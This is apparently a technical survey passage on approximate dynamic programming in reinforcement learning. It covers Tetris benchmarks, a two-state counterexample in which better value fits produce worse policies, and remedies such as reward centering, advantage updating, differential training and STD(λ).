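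In the same year Bertsekas and Sergey Ioffe used a linear class with 22 features: the ten column heights, the nine differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height, the number of holes and a constant. Their algorithm, λ-policy iteration, ranges from value iteration at λ = 0 to policy iteration at λ = 1. The score rose very quickly and then collapsed, which later authors interpreted as a case of policy oscillation.

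Other researchers then tried the same features with other methods. Kakade used a policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return, and Furmston and Barber used a related search. Farias and Van Roy fitted values by linear programming, while Petrik and Scherrer ran value iteration with a much lower discount factor. Scherrer revisited the 1996 experiment in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (2013).

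Szita and Lőrincz used the cross-entropy method, which does not estimate values. It draws many weight vectors from a normal distribution, plays games with each, keeps roughly the best tenth, moves the distribution towards them, and repeats. The program still scores boards with a weighted sum of features, but the sum does not have to predict how many rows will be cleared.

The scores below come from Wagner and from *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013).

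| Authors | Method | Rows per game |
|---|---|---|
| Bertsekas and Ioffe, 1996 | λ-policy iteration | 3,200 |
| Scherrer, 2013 | λ-policy iteration, bug corrected | 4,000 |
| Farias and Van Roy, 2006 | linear programming | 4,700 |
| Kakade, 2001 | natural policy gradient | 6,800 |
| Furmston and Barber, 2012 | approximate Newton policy search | 14,000 |
| Petrik and Scherrer, 2008 | value iteration, lower discount factor | about 20,000 |
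| Szita and Lőrincz, 2006 | cross-entropy | 350,000 |

Scores vary greatly from game to game and depend on implementation details, so small differences in this table mean little. But the cross-entropy score is almost 90 times that of the corrected λ-policy iteration. The bug that Scherrer corrected is also relevant to explaining the collapse, because the learning curves were more stable without it.

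Better features raised the scores further. Pierre Dellacherie's program, which used six features and weights set by hand, removed about 5 million rows per game. In *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, Thiery and Scherrer tuned the weights of nine features, including Dellacherie's. They reported about 35 million rows on the simplified version of the game that most researchers use, and at least 910,000 on the original.

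### Wagner's case against oscillation

Bertsekas suggested in his survey that oscillation between poor policies might explain the bad Tetris results. Wagner tested this idea, starting from a connection between greedy methods and policy gradients. Suppose a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where a small $\tau$ makes it nearly greedy. In the class of algorithms he studied, a greedy update equals an infinitely long step along the natural gradient, which accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Oscillation occurs when the best reachable policy is a random mixture of actions and such steps repeatedly overshoot it. Shorter steps can converge to the mixture.

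He then ran both kinds of algorithm on Tetris with the 22 features, starting from a policy that scored about 20. The policy degraded under nearly greedy policy iteration, and adding a suitable amount of randomness prevented this. A policy-gradient method with a step size of $10^{10}$ and a limit on the size of its parameters reproduced the degradation. With a different value estimator, both methods reached scores of about 50,000 within two iterations but did not stay at that level.

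He did find conditions that favour oscillation in several runs, but with suitable settings the oscillations were mostly temporary. However, all the algorithms fit the values by solving systems of linear equations, and these systems quickly became ill-conditioned, which means that tiny errors in the data cause large errors in the weights. With one estimator, the condition number, which measures this sensitivity, was typically above $10^9$ by the time progress stopped. Discount factors that were too high gave worse scores and worse conditioning, which is consistent with Petrik and Scherrer's success with a lower one.

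Wagner concluded that numerical instability, perhaps together with too little exploration, was a more likely cause than oscillation. The strongest evidence is that the gradient methods, which do not have to make greedy jumps, also stalled. The effect of added randomness is weaker evidence, because randomness would help against oscillation but could also help by producing more varied data. He did not show that fixing the conditioning alone would close the performance gap with the cross-entropy method.

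### Approximate dynamic programming catches up

Gabillon and colleagues conjectured that in Tetris, good policies are easier to represent than their value functions. They tested an algorithm called classification-based modified policy iteration, which keeps a policy and a value function as separate objects. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a sample of boards. For each possible placement, simulate the current policy for a few further moves, add up the rewards, and add the value estimate of the last board. This gives an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ for every placement.
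2. Fit the value function to the simulated returns by least squares.
3. Find a new policy $\pi$ that minimises the average of $\max_a \hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the sampled boards.
4. Start the next round with the new policy and value function.

The quantity in step 3 is the estimated loss from choosing the wrong placement. An error common to all placements on a board cancels out, and confusing two nearly equal placements adds almost nothing to this loss. Least squares on values instead penalizes every error by its size, regardless of how much it worsens the choice of placement.

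With the nine features on the full board, this algorithm averaged 21 million rows after six rounds, and cross-entropy averaged 20 million after eight. The algorithm used 256 million simulated moves, while cross-entropy used 1.7 billion. It needed fewer because it can compare candidate policies on stored estimates without playing new games. Its best policy removed 51 million rows per game, a record at the time. λ-policy iteration reached only 2,500 rows, although with a far smaller simulation budget per round.

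Value estimates still helped in some settings. On a smaller 10 by 10 board, the full algorithm scored 4,300, and a version without a value function scored 3,400. λ-policy iteration scored 400 with the nine features and 800 with five extra ones. But with the 22 older features, adding the value function made no real difference, and both versions needed a much larger budget to match cross-entropy's score of about 500.

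The sampled boards came from games played by one of Thiery and Scherrer's strong controllers, so the algorithm had some expert help. Gabillon and colleagues got significantly better results when they added boards of more varied heights, consistent with what Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found in 1996.

### Tetris as evidence of degradation

The Tetris results are good evidence that fitting values can miss much better policies in the same class. The cross-entropy programs choose moves greedily using the same weighted sums of 22 features, so any method that fitted values with those features could have produced the weights that clear 350,000 rows. The results do not show why those methods missed them. A NeurIPS reviewer of Gabillon and colleagues' paper was convinced that the standard features do not suit value functions, but noted that the paper did not identify the reason.

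It is much less clear that the collapses were policy degradation, because the learning curves of Wagner and of Gabillon and colleagues show rows removed, not value error. If ill-conditioned equations made the value estimates less accurate, a falling score would be expected. A bug in the 1996 program may also have contributed to the best-known collapse. Measuring value error in Tetris would require a policy's true values over a vast number of boards, so a clear demonstration of degradation needs a problem small enough to calculate the values, the error and the return exactly.

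## The two-state example of Baxter and Bartlett, 1999 to 2001

With only two states, the value error, the return and the best policy can be worked out in a few lines of algebra. In 1999, Weaver and Baxter gave a two-state example in which temporal-difference learning starts at an optimal policy and ends at a bad one. That July, Baxter and Bartlett cited it in *Direct Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* as a case where a value-function method fails to improve the policy. The journal version, *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, published in November 2001, has a simpler example of their own in Appendix A. They described the phenomenon as long known, and wanted to show it in the simplest possible system and give geometric intuition for it.

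### The problem and its true values

An agent moves between state 1 and state 2. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 2 and nothing for each step in state 1. In both states the agent can choose between a good action, which leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and to state 1 with probability 1/3, and a bad action, which swaps these probabilities.

The optimal policy always takes the good action. The agent then spends two-thirds of its time in state 2, so its average reward is 2/3 per step. If it always takes the bad action, its average reward is 1/3, the lowest of any policy.

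The true values under the optimal policy take two steps:

1. The next state depends on the action but not on the current state. The two states therefore differ only in their immediate reward, and $V(2) = V(1) + 1$.
2. The Bellman equation for state 1 is $V(1) = \gamma\big[\tfrac13 V(1) + \tfrac23 (V(1)+1)\big]$, which gives $V(1) = \dfrac{2\gamma}{3(1-\gamma)}$.

Baxter and Bartlett drew their picture of the problem for $\gamma = 3/5$, where the true values are 1 and 2.

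The function class has a single feature, equal to 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a single weight $w$. The estimates are therefore $\hat V(1) = 2w$ and $\hat V(2) = w$. The reward for the current step is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the estimates for the next state affect the greedy choice. The lookahead value of the good action exceeds that of the bad one by

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{3}\big(\hat V(2) - \hat V(1)\big) = -\tfrac{\gamma}{3}\,w.$$

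The greedy policy is optimal when $w$ is negative and always takes the bad action when $w$ is positive, so it changes only at $w=0$.

### The best fit has the wrong sign

Suppose TD(1) observes an agent that follows the optimal policy throughout. The convergence theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applies, so the weight converges to the one with the least weighted mean-squared error under the on-policy distribution, which is 1/3 for state 1 and 2/3 for state 2:

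$$E(w) = \tfrac13\big(2w - V(1)\big)^2 + \tfrac23\big(w - V(2)\big)^2.$$

1. The derivative is $\tfrac43(2w - V(1)) + \tfrac43(w - V(2))$. Setting it to zero gives $3w = V(1) + V(2)$.
2. The two true values add up to $1 + \dfrac{4\gamma}{3(1-\gamma)} = \dfrac{3+\gamma}{3(1-\gamma)}$.
3. The best weight is therefore

$$w^* = \frac{3+\gamma}{9(1-\gamma)}.$$

This is positive for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, so the best fit always gives the worst policy.

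At $\gamma = 3/5$ the best weight is exactly 1 and the error simplifies to $E(w) = 2w^2 - 4w + 3$. If training starts at $w=-1$ and moves steadily towards the best fit, it passes through these points:

| Weight | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Weighted mean-squared error | Maximum error | Average reward of greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2, −1 | 9 | 3 | 2/3 |
| −0.5 | −1, −0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
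| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The error falls by a factor of nine while the average reward halves. Every weight with an error below 3 lies between 0 and 2, so any estimate in this class with an error that low gives the worst policy.

The starting estimate is 3 too low in both states, which is harmless because the estimated difference between them is still exactly right. The best fit is 1 too high in state 1 and 1 too low in state 2, so training makes the estimates more accurate but reverses the ranking of the states.

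In their introduction, Baxter and Bartlett warn that the new greedy policy can be worse than the old one by as much as the maximum error of the value estimate. In this example, switching to the greedy policy lowers the value of each state by $\gamma/(3(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma=3/5$ this loss is 0.5, half the maximum error of the best fit. The loss equals the maximum error at $\gamma=6/7$ and exceeds it for larger discount factors. At $\gamma=0.99$ the switch lowers the state values from 66 and 67 to 33 and 34, a loss of 33, while the maximum error is about 22.7.

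### A projection that ignores the border

The appendix plots each pair of state values as a point in a plane, with the value of state 1 on the horizontal axis and the value of state 2 on the vertical axis. The two values are equal on the diagonal. The greedy policy takes the good action above the diagonal and the bad action below it.

The estimates $(2w, w)$ form a line through the origin with slope 1/2. This line is below the diagonal to the right of the origin and above it to the left, so the estimates rank state 2 above state 1 only when both are negative. But the true values, 1 and 2, are both positive.

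Baxter and Bartlett scale each axis by the square root of the share of time the agent spends in that state, so the squared distance between two points is the weighted mean-squared error. Minimising the error means finding the point on the line nearest to the true values, which is their perpendicular projection onto the line. This calculation doesn't use the border between the policies, and the projection is at $(2, 1)$, on the wrong side of the diagonal.

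Raising the discount factor moves the true values up and to the right, parallel to the diagonal, because both grow roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ while state 2 stays worth exactly 1 more than state 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the true values are 66 and 67, and the best fit is about 88.7 and 44.3. The fit matches the average of the true values, 66.5, exactly, but on this line it can do so only by putting state 1 about 44.3 above state 2, even though state 2 is worth more.

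### Further rounds of training

So far the agent has acted optimally while TD(1) learned from its behaviour. In approximate policy iteration, it would now switch to the greedy policy for the fitted values, which always takes the bad action. At $\gamma = 3/5$ the true values under this policy are 0.5 and 1.5, and the agent spends two-thirds of its time in state 1. The best weight is $7/18$, about 0.39. It is positive again, so the policy doesn't change and the algorithm stops.

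The weighted mean-squared error of this last fit is about 0.46. Someone watching only the value error would have seen it fall from 9 to 1 to 0.46 and concluded that training was going well.

The best weight is positive for every policy in this problem, because rewards are never negative and state 2 always has a positive value. The greedy policy for any positive weight is the worst one, so policy iteration reaches it after one round from any starting point and stays there, instead of switching endlessly as in Young and Sutton's example.

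Approximate value iteration ends there too. If it starts from $w=-1$ and weights the states by the greedy policy's distribution, $w$ is −0.2 after one round and 0.23 after two, then settles at 0.25.

### Changes that make no difference

Changing λ doesn't help. TD(0) converges to a different weight, $3/(9-8\gamma)$, but this weight is also positive for every discount factor.

Weighting the states differently doesn't correct the ranking either. For $\gamma$ above 0, both true values and both features are positive, so the least-squares weight is positive whatever share each state gets. In the earlier straight-line example, however, visiting one state less often was enough to correct the ranking.

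Minimising the maximum error, which the classical bounds such as Singh and Yee's use, would lead to the same bad policy as minimising the squared error. At the least-squares fit, the errors in the two states are equal in size and opposite in sign for every discount factor. Moving the weight in either direction makes one of them larger, so this fit also has the smallest maximum error.

### A second feature

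Adding a second feature that is not a multiple of the first removes the effect. Two independent features can represent any pair of values, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(λ) finds the true values whenever the features can represent them. With a constant as the second feature, the estimate becomes $w\phi(s) + b$, where $\phi(s)$ is the original feature. The fit at $\gamma=3/5$ is $w=-1$ and $b=3$, which gives the values 1 and 2 exactly. The table starts from the same weight, but without the constant its estimates are 3 too low.

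Baxter and Bartlett knew this and chose one feature so that the estimate would really be an approximation. With two states there is no room for anything in between. The three-state problem of Weaver and Baxter does have room, since it uses two features. State C is the best state, and the optimal policy always takes the action that leads there with probability 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the true values of A, B and C are 12.16, 12.16 and 12.96. The features are:

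| State | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12/18 | 6/18 |
| B | 6/18 | 12/18 |
| C | 5/18 | 5/18 |

TD(λ) started with weights of −10 and −10, which rank C highest. After two million iterations the weights had reached about 35.27 and 4.46, giving estimates of about 25.0, 14.7 and 11.0. C, the best state, now ranked last, even though the weighted mean-squared error had fallen from about 372 to about 10.

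*Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, by Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001, online 2011), includes a similar problem with three states and two features. It describes the features as a "rather odd choice", made to ensure that TD(1) would abandon the optimal policy it observes.

### Subtracting a constant from the rewards

The most revealing change leaves the function class alone. Suppose every reward is lower by 1, so that state 1 earns −1 and state 2 earns 0. The agent's decision problem is the same as before, because the interaction never ends and every policy loses exactly 1 per step. But every value drops by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2.5 at $\gamma = 3/5$, and the true values become −1.5 and −0.5. The best weight is now

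$$w^* = \frac{-1.5-0.5}{3} = -\frac23.$$

The estimates are −4/3 and −2/3, and the greedy policy is optimal.

In the plane, the shift moves the true values down and to the left, parallel to the diagonal, while the line of estimates stays fixed. The projection moves along the line and passes through the origin when the shift reaches −0.6. Subtracting more than that gives the right policy, while adding a constant to the rewards moves the fit further into the wrong region. The same happens in the three-state problem, where subtracting 1 from each reward gives estimates of about −13.4, −9.0 and −6.2, which rank C first.

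The number to subtract, 1 in this example, can be chosen systematically. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) recommend subtracting the average reward. They start from David Blackwell's 1962 decomposition of a state's value into two parts. The first is the policy's average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is the same in every state. The second is a relative part that stays moderate as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and only this part matters for which action is best.

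In the two-state problem, centering gives the best policy relative values of −2/3 and 1/3 and a best weight of −1/9 at every discount factor. The bad policy has an average reward of 1/3, relative values of −1/3 and 2/3, and a best weight of −2/27. Both weights are negative, so with centering, one round of policy iteration goes from the worst policy to the best, and later rounds stay there.

Naik and colleagues also tested how much a reward offset matters. In one task, an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority as they arrive at a group of servers. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all the rewards and ran Q-learning on each version. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five, while the centered version behaved about the same on all of them. At $\gamma=0.99$, the ordinary algorithm learned values of around 268 for states it met late in training, and the centered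 one learned values of around 0.4.

This experiment used a table with one number per state and action, so a restricted function class cannot be the reason. Each entry had to learn the same large constant separately before the differences between actions could show. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found the same sensitivity in five deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. All five did poorly when the rewards shared an offset, and centering the rewards removed the sensitivity. Both studies compare the rewards that agents earned, so they are evidence that offsets hurt learning, which is a broader finding than policy degradation.

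Centering doesn't apply directly to tasks that end, because the number of steps in them depends on the policy. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. After centering, every reward would be 0, so reaching the goal quickly would no longer be better than wandering about.

An offset does not explain every case of policy degradation. In the straight-line example with true values of 0, 10 and 8, the line can have any intercept. If all three values rise by 100, the best line also rises by 100 and still ranks the last two states in the wrong order. The ranking is wrong because no straight line can match the shape of that value function.

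### Weaver and Baxter's two-state problem

The 1999 problem that inspired the appendix has the same feature values, 2 and 1, and almost the same structure. It has two states, A and B, and the better action leads to B with probability 0.8. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when it moves from B to B. At $\gamma=0.5$, the true values are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

Weaver and Baxter started TD(λ) at $w=-10$, where the estimated values of the two states are −20 and −10, and plotted the estimates every 50 iterations. The estimates moved along the line through the origin and stopped at 1.76 and 0.88. The error fell from about 190 to about 0.5.

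By their account, the resulting policy always takes the worse action, since A now has the higher estimate. That is right if the agent compares only the estimates of the next states. But a full one-step lookahead also counts the immediate reward, which here depends on where the agent lands. With this lookahead, the agent takes the worse action in state A but still takes the better one in state B, where the chance of earning 1 by staying outweighs the misleading estimates. The average reward then falls from 0.64 to 0.40. It would fall to 0.04 if the agent ignored the immediate reward.

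The policy gets worse either way. The 2001 version avoids the ambiguity because its reward depends only on the current state and so cancels out when actions are compared.

### What the example proves

The appendix is a counterexample to the claim that if an estimate of a policy's values becomes more accurate, the greedy policy must be at least as good as before. The usual explanations for such a failure do not apply, because the function class contains a value function whose greedy policy is optimal, the data come from an optimal agent that visits both states often, and the fit minimizes the error exactly, with no sampling noise or divergence.

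The example shows much less about how often the best fit gives a worse policy. One can get some idea by keeping the problem and $\gamma = 3/5$ but replacing the feature values 2 and 1 with any other pair $a$ and $b$. As long as $a$ and $b$ differ, all weights of one sign give the optimal policy. The best fit gives the wrong policy when $(a+4b)(b-a)$ is negative. If both features are positive, this happens exactly when the worse state has the larger one. If the direction of $(a,b)$ from the origin is random, it happens about a third of the time. With centered rewards, the best fit never gives the wrong policy in this problem, for any unequal $a$ and $b$.

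The figure of one third cannot be used to predict what happens in real systems, because nobody draws features at random. A designer would normally try to choose features that increase with the value of a state, and would include a constant. But large problems have far more states than features, so the features can almost never represent the value function exactly, even with a constant included.

The boundary between policies is also unusually simple in this example, which has only two policies and one weight. In a larger problem, a fit may reverse the ranking in a few unimportant states and barely affect performance, or it may lead to a bad policy only temporarily. Weaver and Baxter used backgammon to test whether this happens in practice.

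## 1999 to 2006: degradation seen in training, and learning differences instead of values

Nobody can calculate the true values in backgammon, so Weaver and Baxter estimated the value error by simulation. Their program was similar to Tesauro's but simpler. It had no hidden layer and scored a position by passing a weighted sum of 209 inputs through a squashing function. Of the inputs, 200 described the board, eight were hand-coded features such as the chance of hitting an exposed checker, and the last was a constant.

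They trained many of these networks from random weights, using TD(λ) and self-play. To track progress, they had each network play at least 2,000 games against PUBEVAL, a fixed, hand-coded program, and recorded the share it won. In about half the runs, the share rose, dropped noticeably, then recovered and levelled off at about 0.8. In the other runs, it climbed fairly steadily to a similar level. A smaller learning rate or a larger λ made the dip shallower but did not remove it. Results were similar against other opponents of about PUBEVAL's strength.

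### Measuring the error in backgammon

Self-play makes it hard to check whether the value error was falling during the dips, because every update changes the player and with it the true values it is supposed to learn. Weaver and Baxter therefore separated the player from the learner. They took a network that had trained for 6,500 games and was in a run that got worse from there, and froze it. A copy of it learned by TD(0) from watching the frozen network play. They measured the copy's error as follows:

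1. They collected 2,000 positions from games between the frozen network and PUBEVAL.
2. They played each position out 200 times and averaged the results to estimate its true value.
3. As the copy trained, they computed its squared error against these averages, and took the mean over the 2,000 positions.

Common types of position turn up more often in such a sample, so the mean is weighted by how often each type is visited. Averages of 200 games are noisy, and the noise inflates the measured error. But it adds the same expected amount at every stage of training, so it cannot make the error fall.

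The copy's win rate against PUBEVAL fell from 0.46 to 0.30. At first its estimated error rose, so a worse policy was to be expected. Then the error dropped by half while the win rate kept falling.

The drop of 0.16 is unlikely to be luck, since it is about ten times the standard error of the difference if each measurement again used 2,000 games. But Weaver and Baxter show this experiment for a single run, and they picked the starting network because its policy was about to get worse. The result shows that degradation can happen in a real game, but it is little evidence of how often it does. In the self-play runs, the networks that dipped also recovered, so they lost training time but apparently no final strength.

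### Thirteen states and one hidden unit

Anderson (2000), in *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function*, used a task small enough to show what goes wrong inside the network. The agent has to get from state 1 to state 13 along a row of 13 states. In states 1 to 4, action A moves it forward and action B moves it back. From state 5 onwards, the actions swap. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that entering states 8, 9 and 10 gives −7, −6 and −5. A trial ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Anderson gives the best possible return as −28, although the rewards he lists add up to −27.

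The agent learned by Q-learning with a network that had one hidden unit, whose output $h(s)$ is an S-shaped curve. Its estimates have the form

$$\hat Q(s,A) = a + b\,h(s), \qquad \hat Q(s,B) = c + d\,h(s).$$

Both are the same curve, stretched and shifted, so they can cross at most once. The optimal policy requires only one crossing, between states 4 and 5. But the curve has only one steep part, and it also has to fit the values, which climb slowly up to state 7 and then steeply, from −21 there to −3 at state 10.

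Anderson ran 100,000 trials. The return was between −120 and −180 at first and came close to −28 at trial 33,000, then repeatedly fell to about −100 and recovered. At trial 33,000 the two curves crossed in the right place but fitted the low-value states badly. By trial 43,150 they fitted those states well, but the crossing had moved, so the agent preferred the wrong action in states 5 and 6. Such an agent moves back and forth between states 4 and 5 until the 100 steps run out.

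The recoveries probably happen because an agent stuck at state 5 no longer visits states 8 to 10, so updates stop pulling the curve towards their values and it drifts back. Anderson did not plot the total value error, so the evidence that accuracy improved as the policy failed is the better fit in the costly states.

Adding a second hidden unit fixed the problem. The return stayed near −28, and the two units learned curves very similar to the two that the single unit had alternated between. The agent still took action A in state 4 with a probability of only about 0.6, and more training did not raise it. With a method that learns a policy without a value function, the return also stayed near −28, even with a single hidden unit.

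Anderson called the experiment only an illustration and wrote that it supports no general conclusion about whether learning policies or learning value functions is better. He suggested comparing the complexity of the two in larger, realistic problems. He argued that an optimal value function is probably at least as complex as the optimal policy, because it has to represent every border between regions where different actions are best and also the variation in value within each region, which has no effect on the policy. Gabillon and colleagues later made much the same conjecture about Tetris.

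### Advantage updating

If variation between states takes up capacity that the choice of action needs, an obvious repair is to store the differences between actions separately. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, had already proposed this for a related reason. One wrong action in a long run of good ones usually costs little, so the $Q$ values of the actions in one state are close together, while the values of different states can be far apart. The shorter the time step $\Delta t$, the smaller the gaps between actions, and in the limit $Q$ contains no information about the policy at all. Baird's remedy was the advantage,

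$$A^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\Big[Q^*(s,a) - \max_b Q^*(s,b)\Big],$$

which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Dividing by $\Delta t$ stops the gaps from vanishing. The algorithm stores estimates of both $V$ and $A$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm does the following:

1. Move $A(s,a)$ a small step towards $\max_b A(s,b) + \frac{1}{\Delta t}\big[r + \gamma^{\Delta t} V(s') - V(s)\big]$.
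2. If this changed the largest advantage in $s$, change $V(s)$ in proportion.
3. In randomly chosen states, lower or raise the advantages so that the largest one moves towards zero.

Baird tested it on a control problem with one number $x$ as the state. The action $u$ sets the speed at which $x$ changes, and the reward accumulates at a rate of $-x^2-u^2$. For short time steps and no discounting, the optimal $Q$ function is approximately

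$$Q^*(x,u) \approx -x^2 - \Delta t\,(x+u)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on the action. At $\Delta t = 0.0001$ it is 10,000 times smaller than the first, so a tiny relative error in fitting $-x^2$ can swamp it. The advantage is approximately $-(x+u)^2$ whatever the time step. Baird counted how many steps of training each method needed before its policy was correct to within 0.001:

| Length of time step | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
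|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.0000003 | about 34.7 million | 216 |

He tuned the learning rates for Q-learning more thoroughly than those for his own method, so the tuning did not favor advantage updating. The function classes contained the exact solutions in this problem, so the result concerns precision during learning. Anderson's network, in contrast, lacked the capacity for an exact fit.

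The algorithm was less reliable in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994), which applied it to a simulated missile chasing a plane. The original version was too unstable to give meaningful results. A version that follows the gradient of the squared error in the Bellman equations learned the right policy at every time-step size tested, and beat both forms of Q-learning.

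A deeper limitation is that Baird's algorithm, like most others, still learns the absolute values $V$, because advantages do not appear to satisfy a Bellman equation of their own. Dayan and Singh (1995) pointed out in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits* that improving a policy requires only relative values. In a maze with a penalty for each move, the advantages might be −1, 0 or 1, while the values range up to the greatest distance from the goal. Dayan and Singh avoided computing absolute values in smooth control problems by using a model of the system and the slopes of the value function.

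In the two-state problem of Baxter and Bartlett, suppose $V$ has only their single feature and the advantages are exact given that $V$. The advantage of the good action minus that of the bad one is then $\tfrac{\gamma}{3}\big(\hat V(2)-\hat V(1)\big)$, the same comparison that went wrong before. Advantage updating helps when large state values obscure small differences between actions, but not when the function class for $V$ gives the wrong ranking of the next states.

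The basic idea was still in use in 2023, when *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* described an algorithm that learns the value function and the advantage function directly. The paper reports that the algorithm needs less data than Q-learning, both with tables and with deep networks on 57 Atari games.

### Differential training

In 1997 Bertsekas proposed differential training, which learns the difference in value between two states. It runs two independent copies of the system side by side under the same policy. If their states are $s$ and $\hat s$, the difference $G(s,\hat s) = V(s) - V(\hat s)$ obeys a Bellman equation in which the reward is the difference between the two copies' rewards, so ordinary TD(λ) can learn it. With linear features, the estimate is $w\cdot(\phi(s)-\phi(\hat s))$.

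Any error that the two states share cancels. Backgammon players rely on this when they evaluate moves by simulation. According to the manual of GNU Backgammon, a free program, simulations that stop before the end of the game are more reliable for comparing two moves than for estimating how good either position is, because the systematic errors in the two estimates tend to be similar.

In Baxter and Bartlett's problem, the features of the two states differ by 1 and their true values by −1, so differential training at λ = 1 gives a weight of −1. This weight has the right sign and is the same for every discount factor and every constant added to the rewards.

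### STD(λ)

Differential training compares any two states that the copies happen to occupy, including pairs between which the agent never has to choose. Weaver and Baxter wanted to train only on pairs that compete. They considered binary decision processes, in which each state has at most two possible next states, and called these two siblings. Their algorithm, STD(λ), for state-temporal difference, uses both the state $s_t$ that the agent reached and the sibling $s'_t$ that it could have reached instead:

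$$d_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s'_{t+1})\big] - \big[\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s'_t)\big],$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha_t\, d_t\, z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = \gamma\lambda z_t + \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a small step size, and $z$ is a decaying sum of recent feature differences. The update is TD(λ) with each state's features replaced by the difference between its features and its sibling's, so with linear features it converges under the same conditions as TD(λ).

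It does not quite converge to the true differences. The rewards come only from the path that the agent took, and a single run of experience contains no estimate of what the sibling would have earned. For siblings $i$ and $j$, the fit aims $\hat V(i)-\hat V(j)$ at

$$\eta_i V(i) - \eta_j V(j),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the probability of going to $i$ when the choice is between these two. If the agent tosses a coin, the target is half the true difference, which has the right sign. Otherwise it leans towards the state that the agent already visits more. Weaver and Baxter conjectured that no algorithm with limited memory can aim at the true differences in general.

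They proved a guarantee for their two-state system. If STD(1) learns from an agent that acts greedily on any starting weight, the greedy policy for the final weight is no worse than the agent's policy. Under an optimal policy, the better state has both the higher value and the higher probability, so the target has the right sign and the policy stays optimal. If the agent follows the bad policy, the final policy can't be worse because no worse policy exists. In their experiment, the weight started at 0.88, where TD(λ) had ended up, and moved to about −0.98, which gives the optimal policy. Every other starting weight led to the same result.

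A guarantee that the policy gets no worse still allows it to stay bad, as in Baxter and Bartlett's version of the problem. An agent that always takes the bad action visits state 1 twice as often as state 2. At $\gamma = 3/5$, the values of states 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 1.5, so the target for $\hat V(2)-\hat V(1)$ is $\tfrac13(1.5)-\tfrac23(0.5)$, about 0.17, and STD(1) switches to the optimal policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 33 and 34, so the target is about −10.7 and STD(1) keeps the bad policy.

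The argument also requires nonnegative values. Subtracting 1 from every reward, the change that fixed TD(1) in this problem, turns the optimal policy's values at $\gamma=0.99$ into −34 and −33. The target for $\hat V(2)-\hat V(1)$ becomes $\tfrac23(-33)-\tfrac13(-34)$, which is again about −10.7. STD(1) would then learn the worst policy from data generated by an optimal agent.

### Which pairs of states to compare

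Weaver and Baxter also constructed a problem in which differential training fails. It has three states, and the agent chooses only in state B. Action $a_1$ leads to C with probability 0.9 and to A with probability 0.1, and action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. Both A and C lead back to B. C gives a reward of 1, and the other states give none. The only feature equals 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so any positive weight ranks C above A and gives the optimal policy.

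Under that policy the agent spends 5% of its time in A, 50% in B and 45% in C. Two independent copies therefore sit in B and C far more often than in A and C. Leaving out the moments when both are in the same state, the pairs have these weights:

| Pair | Share of comparisons | True difference at $\gamma=0.95$ | Feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| B and A | 9% | 0.44 | 2 |
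| C and B | 83% | 0.56 | −1 |

Fitting the first two pairs requires a positive weight. Fitting the third requires a negative one, because C is worth more than B but has the smaller feature. The third pair dominates the fit, even though the agent never has to choose between B and C. Differential training therefore gives a negative weight at every discount factor (about −0.24 at $\gamma = 0.95$), and the agent prefers A.

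STD(1) compares only A and C. At $\gamma = 0.95$ its weight is about 7.6, which is far larger than the true difference of 1 between the two states but has the correct sign.

Differential training aims at the true differences but averages over the wrong pairs of states, while STD(λ) uses the relevant sibling pairs but has a distorted target. Weaver and Baxter did not claim that STD(λ) is always better, but noted that in many physical systems the number of sibling pairs grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of all pairs grows with its square. Nearly every pair used in differential training is therefore irrelevant to any decision.

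### The acrobot

Their last test was a version of the acrobot, a simulated two-link robot that hangs like a gymnast from a high bar and has a motor only at the joint between the links. Every 0.1 seconds a controller applied a torque of +1 or −1, and the reward was the height of the robot's tip above its lowest possible position, between 0 and 4 metres. The controller picked whichever torque gave the larger value of $|\dot\theta_1 + \dot\theta_2|$, a measure of how fast the links are swinging. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its discounted return was about 24.4, compared with about 0.4 for a controller that made the opposite choices.

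Weaver and Baxter gave the learners one feature, between 0 and 1, which is high when the swinging is slow. A negative weight on this feature reproduces the good controller, and a positive weight gives its opposite. When trained on the good controller's behavior, TD(1) converged to a weight of 13.4 and STD(1) to −394.1.

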